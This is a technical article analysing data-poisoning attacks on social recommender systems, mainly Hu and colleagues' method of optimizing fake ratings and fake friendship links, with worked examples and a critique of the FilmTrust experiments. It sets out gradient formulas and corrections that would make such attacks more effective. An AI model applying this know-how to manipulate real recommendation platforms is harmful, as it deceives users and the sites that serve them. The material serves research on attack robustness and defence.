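| A and *t* | 0.61 | (2, 2.5) | 0.97 | no |
| A and B | 0.80 | (2, 2.5) | 1.07 | yes |
| A, B and *t* | 0.63 | (2, 3.33) | 1.18 | yes |

An account that rates only *t* has no film in common with Eva, so the link's weight is zero and the link has no effect. The fake rating would still move *t*'s factor if the item factors could change. The account that rates A and B succeeds without rating *t*, because it shifts Eva's predicted preferences towards films like B, including *t*, which has the same factor as B.

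The need for broad overlap comes from how Hu and colleagues define the weight. Under the original definition by Ma and colleagues, which uses only films both people have rated, the account that rates A and *t* would have a weight of 1, and *t* would reach 1.17. If every friendship had a weight of 1, even the account that rates only *t* would succeed. It would raise *t* to 1.17 and lower *c* to 0.67, because the first component of its factor is zero. The similarity weight, which was meant to improve accuracy, also blocks the crudest fake accounts.

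### How genuine friends change the result

Suppose Eva also has a genuine friend, Finn, who gave A and B the same ratings as she did and has no link to the fake account. Their similarity weight is 1. The second components of their factors now depend on each other:

$$x_{\text{Eva}}=\frac{1+0.63\times3.33+x_{\text{Finn}}}{1+1+0.63+1},\qquad x_{\text{Finn}}=\frac{1+x_{\text{Eva}}}{1+1+1}.$$

The solution is 1.04 for Eva and 0.68 for Finn, and these are also their scores for *t*. Without the fake account, both scores would be 0.5.

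Finn weakens the attack because his factor pulls Eva back towards her old taste. Her score for *t* is lower than the 1.18 she had without him, and only just above *c*. A second friend identical to Finn would lower it to 0.95, too low for the attack to succeed. Users in the Douban data of Ma and colleagues had 13 friends on average, so one fake link would usually compete with many genuine ones, though not all the genuine links would have a weight near 1.

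The attack also raises Finn's score by 0.18, a third of Eva's rise of 0.54, even though he has never had contact with the fake account. If Finn has a friend, Greta, with the same ratings and no other links, Eva's score rises by 0.53, Finn's by 0.14 and Greta's by 0.05. Ma and colleagues saw this "propagation of tastes" as an advantage of their model.

The influence weakens at each step because a person's own ratings, the size penalty and any other friends all limit the change. In this example, neither Finn nor Greta would see *t*, since *c* still scores 1.0 for both. Indirect influence changes a person's list only if the promoted film was already close to entering it or if the attack reaches them through several friends. Hu and colleagues found signs in their experiments that users were affected indirectly.

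### When a link is strong enough to matter

Keeping the fake account's factor fixed overstates the attack, because the link also pulls that factor towards Eva's. When the factor can move, *t*'s predicted score reaches 1.08 without Finn but only 0.96 with him, so one genuine friend is enough to keep *c* on Eva's list.

The example also uses a much stronger social term than Ma and colleagues did. For Epinions, they chose a β of 0.01 and a size penalty equivalent to 0.002 in the notation used here. With these values and without Finn, Eva's one rating of B easily outweighs the link, which raises her score for *t* only from 1.00 to 1.05, while *c* scores 2.00.

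If Eva has rated only A, however, the same fake account raises her score for *t* from 0 to 4.15, because only the tiny size penalty limits the change in her second component. At realistic strengths, a fake link therefore has the most effect in directions about which the user's own ratings provide no information. Anyone with fewer ratings than the model has factors has at least one such direction. Ma and colleagues used ten factors, and their Epinions users averaged only about 12 ratings, so many of them were probably in this position. Links to genuine friends also influence the user's factors in those directions, so the most exposed users are those with few ratings and few friends.

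### Is the user route more selective?

Like the segment attack, later attacks that use only ratings work best when the target users share a taste. *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2020) aimed fake ratings at people who had given 4 or 5 to every film in a chosen set. The effect on them was much larger than the average across all users, for both factorization and neural-network recommenders. *IndirectAD* (2025) describes an attack that looks for a "trigger" item with wide appeal in the target group and uses it as a bridge to the promoted item. Its advantage over an older attack was larger for target users with similar histories than for a random group, in which a single item rarely appeals to everyone.

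*Spattack* (Yan, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) tested how selectively an attacker can reach target users through the item factors while trying to spare everyone else. It studied federated recommenders, where each user's device keeps that user's factor and sends the server only updates to the shared parts of the model, including the item factors. The attacker controls 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of the devices and sends false updates that promote an item to simulated target users and demote it for simulated others. The target users were those who had interacted with every item in a chosen set.

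On three datasets of films and games, the promoted items entered the top five for every target user and for only 4 to 6 per cent of the others. But they entered the top ten for 12 to 58 per cent of the others. Yan and colleagues explain that people's histories overlap too much for an attack to fully separate target users from the rest. Their attacker can also change item factors directly, so someone who can only add ratings would probably do worse.

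The user route can affect people more selectively than the item route because it runs through friendships. If a stranger had exactly Eva's ratings but no chain of friendships to her, the item route would affect the stranger's score for *t* just as much as Eva's. The fake link would leave the stranger's score unchanged, provided the item factors are held fixed.

The user route, however, also affects other items. A change in Eva's factor changes her scores for every film with a second component, so B gains as much as *t*. Similarly, in Shams and Leith's cluster experiment, moving the cluster's average factor raised items similar to the promoted one along with it, whereas updating the promoted item's factor left the other items' scores unchanged. If Eva's list held a rival with the factor (0, 1.2), *t* would stay behind it however far a link raised her second component, because the rival would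 always gain more. To get *t* past a rival of the same kind, the attacker has to change an item factor, which affects other users too.

A combined attack is therefore less precise than a pure link attack. The fake account in the main example rates *t*, which raises *t*'s factor for everyone with similar tastes. The account that rates only A and B avoids this, but it still shifts B's factor and has a weaker effect on Eva. Even a pure link attack also affects the target users' friends. Hu and colleagues reported success rates only for target users, so their experiments don't show how many other people would have seen the promoted film.

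## How are the most effective fake ratings and links computed?

The fake accounts in the examples so far were made by hand. On a site with thousands of films and users, an attacker needs a systematic way to choose which films to rate, what ratings to give and which users to befriend. Hu and colleagues state this choice as an optimization problem and solve it approximately. Their method can find working attacks, but its shortcuts probably make the attacks weaker than they could be. The published formulas also contain errors.

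### One optimization problem inside another

For each fake account *s*, the producer chooses a row of ratings $r_s$ and a row of links $e_s$. He wants the smallest total attack loss over his target users, where the loss is the smooth stand-in for entering their lists:

$$\min_{\{r_s,\,e_s\}}\ \sum_{k\in K}L_k .$$

Each $L_k$ depends on predicted scores, which are computed from factors learned by training on the genuine and fake data together. Training is itself a minimization, so the producer's problem is a bi-level program, an optimization problem whose objective depends on the solution of another. The inner problem is to minimize the site's ordinary training objective with the fake accounts included as additional users.

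The choices have limits:

$$r_{sj}\in\{0,1,\dots,r_{\max}\},\quad \lVert r_s\rVert_0\le n_r,\qquad e_{si}\in\{0,1\},\quad \lVert e_s\rVert_0\le n_e .$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible rating, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the non-zero entries. Hu and colleagues limit the number of links because an attacker has limited resources for making friends, and they limit the number of ratings because a site could easily spot an account that rates far more items than others do.

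An attacker with a different aim only needs to replace the outer objective. For example, the group attack in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a higher average score in one group of users and penalizes it in the other.

### Why the program is hard to solve

The first obstacle is that there are too many possible combinations of fake ratings and links to try them all. FilmTrust has 2,071 films, and Hu and colleagues convert its ratings to a scale from 1 to 8. One fake account can choose and rate ten films in about 4 × 10³⁵ ways, not counting its links. Ratings and links are also whole numbers, so the attacker has no gradient for finding small changes that would help.

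Testing even one set of fake ratings and links takes a lot of computation, because the attacker has to retrain the recommender to see the effect. The attacker could instead differentiate through the training run, but Tang, Wen and Wang (2020) point out in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* that this requires storing all the factors after every training step and then working backwards through them. The time and memory needed both grow in proportion to the number of steps.

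### The algorithm

Hu and colleagues build one fake account at a time:

1. Start the account with no ratings and no links.
2. Keep the links fixed and treat the ratings as continuous numbers. Retrain the recommender, compute the gradient of the loss, and move every rating a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Do this *T* times.
3. Keep the $n_r$ largest ratings, cut them off at 0 and $r_{\max}$, round them to whole numbers, and delete the rest.
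4. Keep the ratings fixed and do the same for the links. Keep the $n_e$ largest, cut them off at 0 and 1, and round each to 0 or 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to *H* times, add the finished account to the data, and start on the next one.

Steps 3 and 4 are a projection, which moves a solution back inside the limits. Fang and colleagues used relaxation, gradient steps and rounding for fake ratings in their 2018 attack on graph-based recommenders. Hu and colleagues extended the approach to links and alternated between ratings and links. With *T* = 20 and *H* = 5, the computer would retrain the recommender 200 times for each fake account.

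The relaxation works better for links than for ratings. If Eva's link to the fake account could have any strength between 0 and 1, her score for *t* would rise steadily with it, from 0.50 to 1.18. The gradient therefore pushes the link towards full strength, and rounding does no harm if the steps are large enough. If the steps are too small and the link reaches only 0.4, rounding it to zero lowers her score from 0.82 back to 0.50.

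A rating of zero means no rating, so when a relaxed rating moves from 0 to 0.1, training treats it as an extremely bad rating. The algorithm also keeps the largest ratings and deletes low ones first, even though a low rating for a rival film might be one of the most useful.

### The effect of a fake link

The attacker still needs the gradient. Hu and colleagues approximate it with the method Li and colleagues used. The trained factors must still satisfy their optimality conditions after a tiny change in the fake data, so differentiating those conditions gives the resulting change in the factors without going back through the whole training run.

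The formula given earlier for a user's factor with social links is an inverse matrix times a sum. For target user *k*, call the matrix before inversion $M_k$ and the sum $b_k$, so that $M_ku_k=b_k$. Increase the link $e_{ks}$ by a tiny amount ε and hold all other factors fixed. Then $b_k$ grows by $2\beta g_{ks}u_s\varepsilon$, and $M_k$ grows by $2\beta g_{ks}\varepsilon$ times the identity. To keep the two sides equal, $u_k$ has to change at the rate

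$$\frac{\partial u_k}{\partial e_{ks}}=2\beta\,g_{ks}\,M_k^{-1}(u_s-u_k).$$

The difference $u_s-u_k$ gives the direction and distance from the target user's factor to the fake account's. The product $2\beta g_{ks}$ is the strength of the pull in that direction. $M_k^{-1}$ measures how freely her factor can move, given her own ratings, the size penalty and her existing friends. The inner product of the result with $v_j$ is the change in her score for film *j*.

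Before Eva has any link, this gives a slope of 0.63 × (3.33 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.89 for her score for *t*. A full link raises the score by only 0.68, because the link also increases $M_k$, which makes her factor harder to change.

To work out how scores affect the loss, the attacker compares *t* with each film on the target user's list. If σ is that film's term in the loss, a small rise in the film's score increases the loss at a rate of σ(1 − σ) per point, and a small rise in *t*'s score decreases it at the same rate. The rate is highest for films whose scores are close to *t*'s. Once *t* is on the list, the published gradient leaves out the effect of raising *t*'s score further but still includes the effect of lowering the other films' scores.

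Li, Di and Chen (2022) argue in *Revisiting Injective Attacks on Recommender Systems* that a user who already sees the promoted item should add nothing to the gradient, since the attacker has nothing more to gain from that user. On a small MovieLens dataset, they found that an existing attack focused mostly on the users who were hardest to reach, with little success. An attacker with several target users would therefore do better to focus on those who can be reached but do not yet see the item.

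### The effect of a fake rating

A fake rating can act through the item route or the user route, so its gradient has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial\hat r_{kt}}{\partial r_{sj}}=u_k^{\top}\frac{\partial v_t}{\partial r_{sj}}+v_t^{\top}\frac{\partial u_k}{\partial r_{sj}} .$$

For the item route, Hu and colleagues use Li and colleagues' formula, in which a fake rating moves only the factor of the film it rates. For the user route, they consider how the rating changes the similarity weight:

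$$\frac{\partial g_{ks}}{\partial r_{sj}}=\frac{r_{kj}}{\lVert r_k\rVert\,\lVert r_s\rVert}-\frac{g_{ks}\,r_{sj}}{\lVert r_s\rVert^{2}} .$$

The first term is larger for films that the target user rated highly. The subtracted term accounts for the increase in the rating vector's length, which lowers the cosine unless the new rating matches one of hers. Hu and colleagues multiply this derivative by $e_{ks}M_k^{-1}(u_s-u_k)$ to get the change in the user factor.

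### A missing factor of 2β

The published formulas for the user route omit 2β, although the optimality condition they follow from contains it. The derivation above shows that 2β belongs in both the link gradient and the user-route part of the rating gradient.

The error is mostly harmless for links because it multiplies the effect of every link by the same factor, 1/(2β). The ranking of links stays the same, and the attacker only takes larger steps.

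The error matters more for ratings, because the formula adds the user route to the item route and only the user route contains the error. The user route gets 50 times its correct weight with β = 0.01, which Ma and colleagues used for Epinions, and 500 times with 0.001, which they used for Douban. The algorithm would then choose ratings almost entirely for their effect on similarity and give little weight to their effect on the promoted film's factor. Hu and colleagues may have used the correct multiplier in their program and omitted it only from the paper.

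### The fake account's own factor

The rating gradient also treats the fake account's factor as fixed. But a fake rating changes that factor, and the link passes the change on to the target user. The full user-route derivative is

$$\frac{\partial u_k}{\partial r_{sj}}=2\beta\,e_{ks}M_k^{-1}\Big[\frac{\partial g_{ks}}{\partial r_{sj}}(u_s-u_k)+g_{ks}\frac{\partial u_s}{\partial r_{sj}}\Big],$$

and Hu and colleagues leave out the last term. Li and colleagues had given a formula for $\partial u_s/\partial r_{sj}$ in the model without links.

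In Eva's case, the missing term changes the answer. Her fake friend has given A a 4, B a 5 and *t* a 5. The table shows how fast Eva's score for *t* rises as each of these ratings increases. The error in the previous section doesn't affect this example because item factors are fixed, the fake account's factor depends only on its own ratings, and 2β is 1.

| Fake rating | Published formula | With the missing term |
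|---|---|---|
| A | +0.067 | +0.067 |
| B | −0.014 | +0.065 |
| *t* | −0.039 | +0.041 |

Lowering the attacker's rating for B from 5 to 4 reduces Eva's score for *t* from 1.18 to 1.11. This contradicts the published formula, under which he should lower his ratings for B and *t* because they make his account less similar to Eva. The lower rating for B does make the account slightly more similar to her, but it has a larger effect in weakening the taste that the account was meant to pass on.

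The item route partly makes up for this, since a higher rating for *t* also raises *t*'s own factor. But if the user route has the wrong sign and is weighted 50 times too heavily, it could easily outweigh the item route.

### Spread through friends

In the published link gradient, only links to a target user affect that user's score. A link to the user's friend has a gradient of zero because the formula holds the friend's factor fixed. The algorithm therefore cannot choose links for their effect through friends, although influence does spread this way in the trained model.

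Such a plan can turn a failed attack into a successful one. With two genuine friends like Finn, Eva's score for *t* reached only 0.95, just below that of *c*. If the fake account also befriends one of the two, that friend raises her score instead of holding it down. Her score becomes 1.06, and *t* replaces *c*. The published gradient, however, assigns no value to this second link.

The error also affects the choice among target users who are friends with one another. A link to the best-connected target may also help the attack on all the others, but the formula counts only its effect on that user. To correct this, the attacker would differentiate all users' optimality conditions together and solve one large system of linear equations. Most pairs of users are not friends, so most of the system's coefficients are zero, and solving it should be practical for a dataset as small as FilmTrust.

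### A start from which nothing moves

Taken literally, the algorithm would leave each account empty. An account starts with no ratings and no links, so its cosine similarity is undefined, and defining it as zero does not help. The user route has no effect without links, and the item route has none because it is proportional to the account's factor, which is zero without ratings. The link gradient also vanishes because the similarity weight is zero.

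Starting with a tiny rating does not solve the problem neatly either, because the cosine depends on a vector's direction, not its length. If the account's only rating is for film A, its similarity to Eva is 0.97, whether the rating is 5 or 0.001. The similarity is 0.24 if the only rating is for B, and 0 if it is for *t*. The first step away from zero therefore has a large and somewhat arbitrary effect. Li and colleagues avoided this by starting from random ratings of random items. Hu and colleagues report that their attacks worked, so their program presumably did something similar.

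### Why the results are a lower bound

Even with correct gradients, the algorithm might not find the best attack. It plans each fake account without considering those that will follow, gradient steps can end in a local minimum, and rounding can undo part of the gain. Hu and colleagues prove no bound on how far the result is from the optimum. (They used only one fake account in their experiments, so planning accounts one at a time cost them nothing there.)

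The measured success rates are still valid, because an attack has worked if the promoted film enters a user's list after retraining, however the attacker chose the fake ratings and links. The rates are therefore a lower bound on what an attacker with the same knowledge and budget could achieve. A defence that stops this algorithm may still fail against a better one.

Experiments on attacks that use only ratings give some idea of how much inexact gradients weaken an attack. Tang and colleagues generated an artificial dataset with 900 genuine users, 100 fake users and 300 items, and trained the recommender in 100 steps. The promoted item's hit ratio for lists of ten was 0.568 when they computed the gradient through all the steps, and 0.368 when they used only the last 5 per cent. With a neural-network model, however, the full gradient did slightly worse than a truncated one, perhaps because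 a little noise helps the search escape a poor local minimum.

On real data the difference can be small in absolute terms. Xie and colleagues added 1 per cent fake users to a MovieLens dataset of about 6,000 users and measured how often at least one of five promoted films entered a list of twenty recommendations. This hit ratio was 0.061 without an attack, 0.067 with Li and colleagues' method and 0.074 with a method based on a more exact gradient. The second method about doubled the gain, but that estimate is rough because results varied by 0.002 to 0.005 between runs.

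Other search methods do not use this gradient. *Multi-agent Attacks for Black-box Social Recommendations* (2023) describes one based on reinforcement learning. *Planning Data Poisoning Attacks on Heterogeneous Recommender Systems in a Multiplayer Setting* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) considers attacks by several competing sellers.

### Influence functions for attacks with ratings only

In *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, Fang, Gong and Liu (2020) attack plain matrix factorization without social links, trying to get an item onto as many users' recommendation lists as possible. Like Hu and colleagues, they relax the ratings to continuous values, build one fake account at a time and differentiate optimality conditions. They add a method for choosing which genuine users to plan the attack around.

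They start from a question about the existing data: how would the predictions for the promoted item change if a particular rating disappeared? Retraining without each rating in turn would take far too long. An influence function estimates the answer from a single trained model:

$$\Delta\hat r_{ot}\approx\frac{1}{|E|}\,\nabla\hat r_{ot}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_{kj} .$$

Here $\Delta\hat r_{ot}$ is the change in user *o*'s score for *t* when user *k*'s rating of item *j* is removed, and $|E|$ is the number of ratings. The gradient $\nabla\ell_{kj}$ measures that rating's direct effect on the factors, $H^{-1}$ is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives and accounts for how all the factors change together, and $\nabla\hat r_{ot}$ converts the change in the factors into a change in the score. The estimate is accurate for small changes, and removing one rating among hundreds of thousands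 is usually a small change.

Fang, Gong and Liu add up the sizes of these changes over all users *o* and all of user *k*'s ratings, and keep the 400 users with the largest totals. They prove that this greedy selection reaches at least 63 per cent of the best possible influence. It actually reaches the exact maximum, because they define a group's influence as the sum of its members' influences. That definition is an approximation, since removing two similar users together can have a different effect from the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

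The attack then minimizes the loss over these 400 users only. It uses the optimized ratings just to choose which films each fake account rates. The promoted film gets the top rating, and the other ratings are random draws around each film's average genuine rating, so that the account looks more ordinary.

In the main experiment, the attacker knew all the data and settings. The dataset came from the review site Yelp and had 11,534 users and 25,229 items. The attacker added 0.5 per cent fake users, or about 58 accounts, to promote ten randomly chosen items. The items' average hit ratio, the share of users who had a given item in their top-ten recommendations, rose from 0.0015 to 0.2262, or from about 17 users to 2,600 per item.

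Most of this gain does not come from the influence function:

| Attack on Yelp, 0.5% fake users | Hit ratio |
|---|---|
| none | 0.0015 |
| Li and colleagues' gradient attack (2016) | 0.1623 |
| new attack, planned around 400 random users | 0.1647 |
| new attack, planned around the 400 most influential users | 0.2262 |
| new attack, planned around all users | 0.2304 |

The older attack already achieved a hit ratio of 0.16. The new one did slightly better with all users than with the 400 most influential. In the other nine combinations of dataset and number of fake accounts, using the influential users gave only slightly better results, so selecting them mainly saves computing time.

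The random ratings were more useful once the site had a detector. Fang, Gong and Liu trained a classifier on 800 fake and 800 genuine users and removed every account it flagged. The hit ratio of their attack fell from 0.2262 to 0.0474, and that of the older attack from 0.1623 to 0.0062. With 3 per cent fake users, however, both attacks still had high hit ratios, at 0.3968 and 0.3301 respectively.

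The large effect on Yelp is probably due more to the recommender than to the attack. The model learns only from observed ratings, and an average item in this dataset has only 20 genuine ones, so 58 fake top ratings outnumber them. The MovieLens model that Xie and colleagues attacked also treats every missing entry as weak evidence that the user is not interested. All 6,000 users therefore influence an item's factor and make it harder to shift, which may be why twice the share of fake accounts raised the hit ratio by only about one percentage point.

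## What did the FilmTrust experiments show?

Hu and colleagues tested their attack on FilmTrust, once on single users and once on circles of friends. In both tests, fake data put the promoted film on more of the target users' lists. Neither test includes a clear comparison with an attack that uses ratings alone, so it is unclear how much the fake links contributed. The evidence that influence spread through friends also conflicts with the success rates in their plot.

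### The dataset

FilmTrust was a research website. Golbeck's 2006 paper *Generating Predictive Movie Recommendations from Trust in Social Networks* describes how its members rated films from half a star to four stars, listed friends and stated how far they trusted each friend's taste. When a member looked up a film, the site predicted her rating from the ratings of the people closest to her in the network, using only those she trusted most. It did not use matrix factorization or lists of top films, so the experiments show how a different algorithm handles FilmTrust's data, not how the site itself would have responded to an attack.

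Hu and colleagues used 35,494 ratings of 2,071 films by 1,642 users, with 1,309 links between users. Guo and colleagues counted 1,853 links in the public dataset, but those are one-way links from a member to someone she trusts. The attacked model requires mutual friendships, so the lower count probably comes from merging the two links between members who trusted each other.

The number of users is harder to explain. *ft_implicit* (2019), the documentation for a public copy, lists the same 35,494 ratings but only 1,508 users. The other 134 were probably people with links but no ratings, although Hu and colleagues say they considered only users with at least one rating. If these people were included, their similarity weights were undefined, and the program must have used a default value.

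The network is also sparse. Users have 1.6 friends on average, compared with 13 on Douban, and at least 300 have none. Genuine friends would therefore do little to offset the influence of a fake link to a randomly chosen user.

In every experiment, the attacker had one fake account and each recommendation list held ten items. Hu and colleagues chose β and the size penalties by cross-validation, comparing how well different settings predicted held-back ratings. They do not report the values, so readers cannot tell how strongly a link influenced a user's factor. Published values vary widely. Guo and colleagues set β to 0.1 for social regularization on FilmTrust, ten times the value Ma and colleagues used for Epinions.

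### Promoting films to one user

In the first test, Hu and colleagues picked three users at random and attacked each one 100 times, once for each of the user's 100 highest-scored films. The fake account could have one link and up to about 40 ratings. As the number of fake ratings grew, the success rate rose from 0.1, the share of these films already on the user's recommendation list, and levelled off at about 0.3.

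The attack added about 60 successes among the 270 films that were not yet listed, or 20 of 90 for the average user. If the films closest to the list were the easiest to promote, those 20 were the ones ranked 11th to 30th. The average user has about 2,050 unrated films, so the attack could then promote only about 1 per cent of them. The test shows that fake data can move a film with an already high predicted score onto the list, but not that it can do the same for an obscure film.

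Three users are also a very small sample. Hu and colleagues report only the average, and an average of 0.3 could mean that the attack worked moderately well on all three users, or that it reached 0.9 for one and had no effect on the other two.

Random differences between training runs cannot by themselves explain the rise. A list always has ten places, so when one film enters by chance, another drops out, and the expected success rate over the 100 films stays at or below 0.1. However, Hu and colleagues also chose the best number of fake ratings separately for each attack, which could make lucky results look like successful attacks. If a film enters the list by luck in 5 per cent of training runs, an attacker who tries ten different numbers of ratings and keeps the best result has a 40 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. Most of these lucky successes would disappear if the site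 trained its model from a different random start.

They describe this selection as cross-validation but do not say what data they held back, so the size of the problem is unknown. Testing each chosen attack on new training runs would remove the problem.

Hu and colleagues also report no run with the same fake ratings but without the link, so the test cannot show how much the link contributed. The entire increase could have come through the item route.

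### Promoting a film to a circle of friends

For the second test, Hu and colleagues took the two users with the most friends and made each one's circle of friends a target group, one with 66 users and the other with 51. The density, or share of possible pairs who are linked, was 0.083 in the larger group and 0.130 in the smaller, compared with about 0.001 in the whole network. Anyone in a circle can also reach anyone else in two steps through the person at its centre, so both groups offer unusually good conditions for influence to spread.

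For each group, the attack promoted one random film that no member had rated. The fake account could rate only one film, and the number of fake links rose to about 14. The success rate increased with the number of links and levelled off at about 0.14, which is seven users in the smaller group or nine in the larger one.

This is surprisingly high compared with the first test, where the promoted films started much closer to the list and the attacker could use many more ratings. Fake links may be very effective in a dense circle, or the two films may have been easy to promote. A film that nobody in a large circle has rated probably has few ratings from anyone. According to Golbeck, the site asked new members to rate any films they had seen from a list of 50 famous ones, so ratings were probably concentrated on well-known films. One fake rating can considerably change the factor of a film with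 few ratings. With only one film per group, the result also depends heavily on which film was drawn.

### Did influence spread through friends?

Hu and colleagues report that in the smaller group, when the fake account had fewer than ten links, the attack reached more users than the account was linked to. They conclude that the attack indirectly affected users with no link to the account.

The plotted results do not fit the claim that successes outnumber links. With nine links, the attack would have to reach at least ten of the 51 users, a success rate of 0.196. The plotted rates go no higher than about 0.14, or seven users, which can outnumber at most six links. The claim would nearly fit the larger group, where nine successes would outnumber up to eight links, so the two groups may have been confused.

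The claim could still be true for a small number of links. In that case, the attack did reach people without a direct link, but not necessarily through their friends, because a fake rating of the promoted film can also affect people anywhere in the network through the item route.

A working link can even make such a rating more effective among people it does not connect. Suppose the fake account is the only one to rate film *t*, and *t* is the only film it rates. Training then gives the film the factor

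$$v_t=\frac{r_{st}}{\lVert u_s\rVert^2+\lambda_2}\,u_s ,$$

which points in the same direction as the account's own factor. Without links, the random start of training decides that direction. A link with a positive weight turns both factors towards the friend's taste. If the friend's factor is (2, 1) and the link is strong enough to give the account almost the same factor, a fake rating of 5 with $\lambda_2=1$ gives the film the factor (1.67, 0.83). Another user with the factor (2, 1) then has a predicted score of 4.2 for *t*, even if no chain of friendships connects her to the account. Members of a circle who share a taste could all be affected in this way.

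### Why did the links have any effect?

These explanations require a positive similarity weight. If the one fake rating was for the promoted film, the stated formula gives every link to a target user a weight of zero, because no target user had rated that film. In that case, the fourteen links would have no effect, and something else must account for the reported rise.

The fake account may have rated a different film that many people in the group had also rated, which would be easy with a famous film. If an account has a single rating, its cosine weight is the target user's rating of that film divided by the length of her rating vector. If she has given 20 films the same rating, the weight is 1/√20, or about 0.22.

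The links would then work, but the promoted film would receive no fake rating, so it could rise only through changes to users' factors. A random film might succeed this way, but its own factor would need to be favourable.

The program may instead have used a different similarity weight from the one in the paper. The alternatives in the literature give very different results for an account with one rating:

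| Similarity weight | Fake rating is for the promoted film | Fake rating is for a film the target user has rated |
|---|---|---|
| cosine over all films, as stated | 0 | 0.22 in the example above |
| cosine over shared films only | undefined | 1 |
| Pearson correlation, rescaled to 0–1 | undefined | undefined |
| every friendship weighted equally | 1 | 1 |

Ma and colleagues tested all of these except the cosine over all films. The problem with short rating vectors was also known. *A Novel Bayesian Similarity Measure for Recommender Systems* (Guo, Zhang and Yorke-Smith, 2013) points out that the Pearson correlation cannot be computed when two people share only one rated film. If a program replaces the undefined correlation with zero, Ma and colleagues' rescaling, which adds 1 and halves the result, gives a weight of 0.5. A fake link between two people with no rated film in common would then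 have a substantial effect.

A programming detail could have the same effect. While the algorithm treats ratings as continuous numbers, the fake account can have small ratings for many films and therefore positive weights with many users. The algorithm later deletes all but one rating. If the program did not then recompute the weights, the links would keep an effect they should have lost.

Finally, the rise may not come from the links. With one film in each of two groups, chance could produce a misleading curve, although noise is unlikely to produce a steady rise followed by a plateau. A different link weight or a fake rating for a shared film seems a more plausible cause. Publishing which film the account rated and the weight of each link would mostly settle the question.

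### Which comparisons are missing?

Hu and colleagues did not test any other attack, so their results do not show whether the optimization was worth the effort. They could have compared it with Li and colleagues' ratings-only attack, or with a simple attack in which an account copies some of the target user's ratings and gives the promoted film the highest rating. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) also describes a 2017 "relation attack" by Yu and colleagues on social recommendation algorithms, although Hu and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet studied poisoning attacks on social recommender systems. The experiments did not include any defence either.

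Using only one dataset is a further weakness, since results in this field often differ between datasets. In 2013, Guo and colleagues compared similarity measures on six datasets and found that two newer measures beat the traditional ones only on the two MovieLens datasets.

Social regularization is also an odd choice for FilmTrust. In the TrustSVD study, Guo and colleagues found that its root mean squared error on this dataset was 0.878, worse than the 0.823 from predicting each user's own average rating for every film, although such an average cannot rank films. Hu and colleagues tuned their model separately, so it may have done better, but they do not report its accuracy. If it was a poor recommender, the attack on it may be weak evidence about attacks on a good one.

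A few additional runs would separate the effect of the links from that of the ratings:

| Run | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| no fake account, several random starts | how often the film enters a list by chance |
| the fake ratings without links | the effect of ratings alone |
| the full attack with item factors held fixed | the effect through user factors alone |
| the full attack without genuine links inside the group | how far influence depends on friendships between target users |
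| the same number of fake links to users outside the group | whether it matters whom the account befriends |

The leftmost point on the group test's plot may already be the run with ratings and no links, but Hu and colleagues do not say whether the account had rated a film by that point. If it had, and the success rate was zero, the rating alone was not enough. The links could still have worked by shifting the film's factor toward the group's taste, so the run with fixed item factors would still be necessary.

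Removing genuine links changes the model even without an attack, so an attack run without those links needs an attack-free baseline that also lacks them. The fake account should keep the same ratings and links in each comparison, because optimizing them again would change more than one thing between runs. Repeating the comparisons over many users, groups and films, and reporting each result, would show whether the original averages were typical.

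## Do fake links work against other models and with less knowledge?

The FilmTrust experiments left open how much fake links add to fake ratings, and they tested only one model and an attacker with full knowledge of it. In other studies, fake links usually made fake ratings more effective against factorization-based models, and an attacker who saw only public information and recommendation lists could use fake links to make a graph-based recommender less accurate. But no published experiment seems to combine fake links, a chosen group of target users and an attacker who does not know the model.

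### Adding links to fake ratings

*Hybrid attacks on model-based social recommender systems* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2017) compared fake ratings alone with a "hybrid attack" that adds fake links. The hybrid attack did more damage in most cases. The FilmTrust study did not make this comparison. The result supports the claim that fake links add to an attack's effect, but it does not show that an attacker can direct that effect at particular people.

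Yu and colleagues also found that the attack had more influence on users and items with few ratings, as the formulas for social regularization predict.

The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* groups this attack with those that follow a pattern fixed in advance. *Meta-Path and Matrix Factorization Based Shilling Detection for Collaborate Filtering* (Zhang, Xiang and Song, 2019) describes such patterns, combining four ways of choosing fake ratings with two ways of choosing links to give eight hybrid attacks. In a "random link attack" the fake accounts link to random users, and in a "targeted link attack" the attacker picks those users according to a plan. "Targeted" here refers to the users the fake accounts link to, who need not be the users the attacker wants to see the item.

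These attacks are also much larger than the single-account attack of Hu and colleagues. In a simulation on FilmTrust, Zhang and colleagues set the number of fake accounts at 10 per cent of users (about 150) and had each rate 5 per cent of the films (about 100).

The choice of fake links also affects how well an attack works. In *Robustness Analysis of Triangle Relations Attack in Social Recommender Systems*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2020) tested two attacks that arrange fake links into triangles, in which three users are all linked to one another. Across five social recommenders and three datasets, fake ratings with triangles worked better than the same ratings alone or with random links.

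Eva's example suggests one possible reason. When she had two genuine friends, the attack succeeded only if the fake account also befriended one of them, forming a triangle of friendships.

### When does a one-way link matter?

Yu and colleagues found that the hybrid attack was effective enough even when genuine users did not link back to the fake accounts. One-way links are much easier to get than mutual ones. The finding can only hold for some models, because a link from a fake account to Ana affects her score in some designs but not in others.

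In social regularization, a one-way link works because the penalty pulls both users in the link. Training counts a one-way link only once, so it has half the pull of a mutual friendship. In Eva's example without Finn, and with the same factors held fixed, a one-way link raises her score for *t* from 0.50 to 0.88, which is still below the rival film's 1.0. The mutual link raised it to 1.18. Two identical fake accounts with one-way links would have the same effect as one mutual friend.

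SocialMF penalizes the distance between an account's factor and the average factor of the people it trusts. If a fake account trusts Ana, training can reduce this penalty by moving her factor. The pull on each trusted person weakens as the account trusts more people, and with ten links it is about a tenth as strong as with one. However, the fake account does not need to have rated any of Ana's films.

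In SoRec and TrustSVD, a fake account's link to Ana has no direct effect on her predictions. It changes only the separate vector that represents her as someone others trust, so it can affect Ben's predictions if he trusts her. To affect Ana's predictions through one-way links, an attacker would have to link to someone she trusts.

| Model | Direct effect of a fake account's one-way link to Ana |
|---|---|
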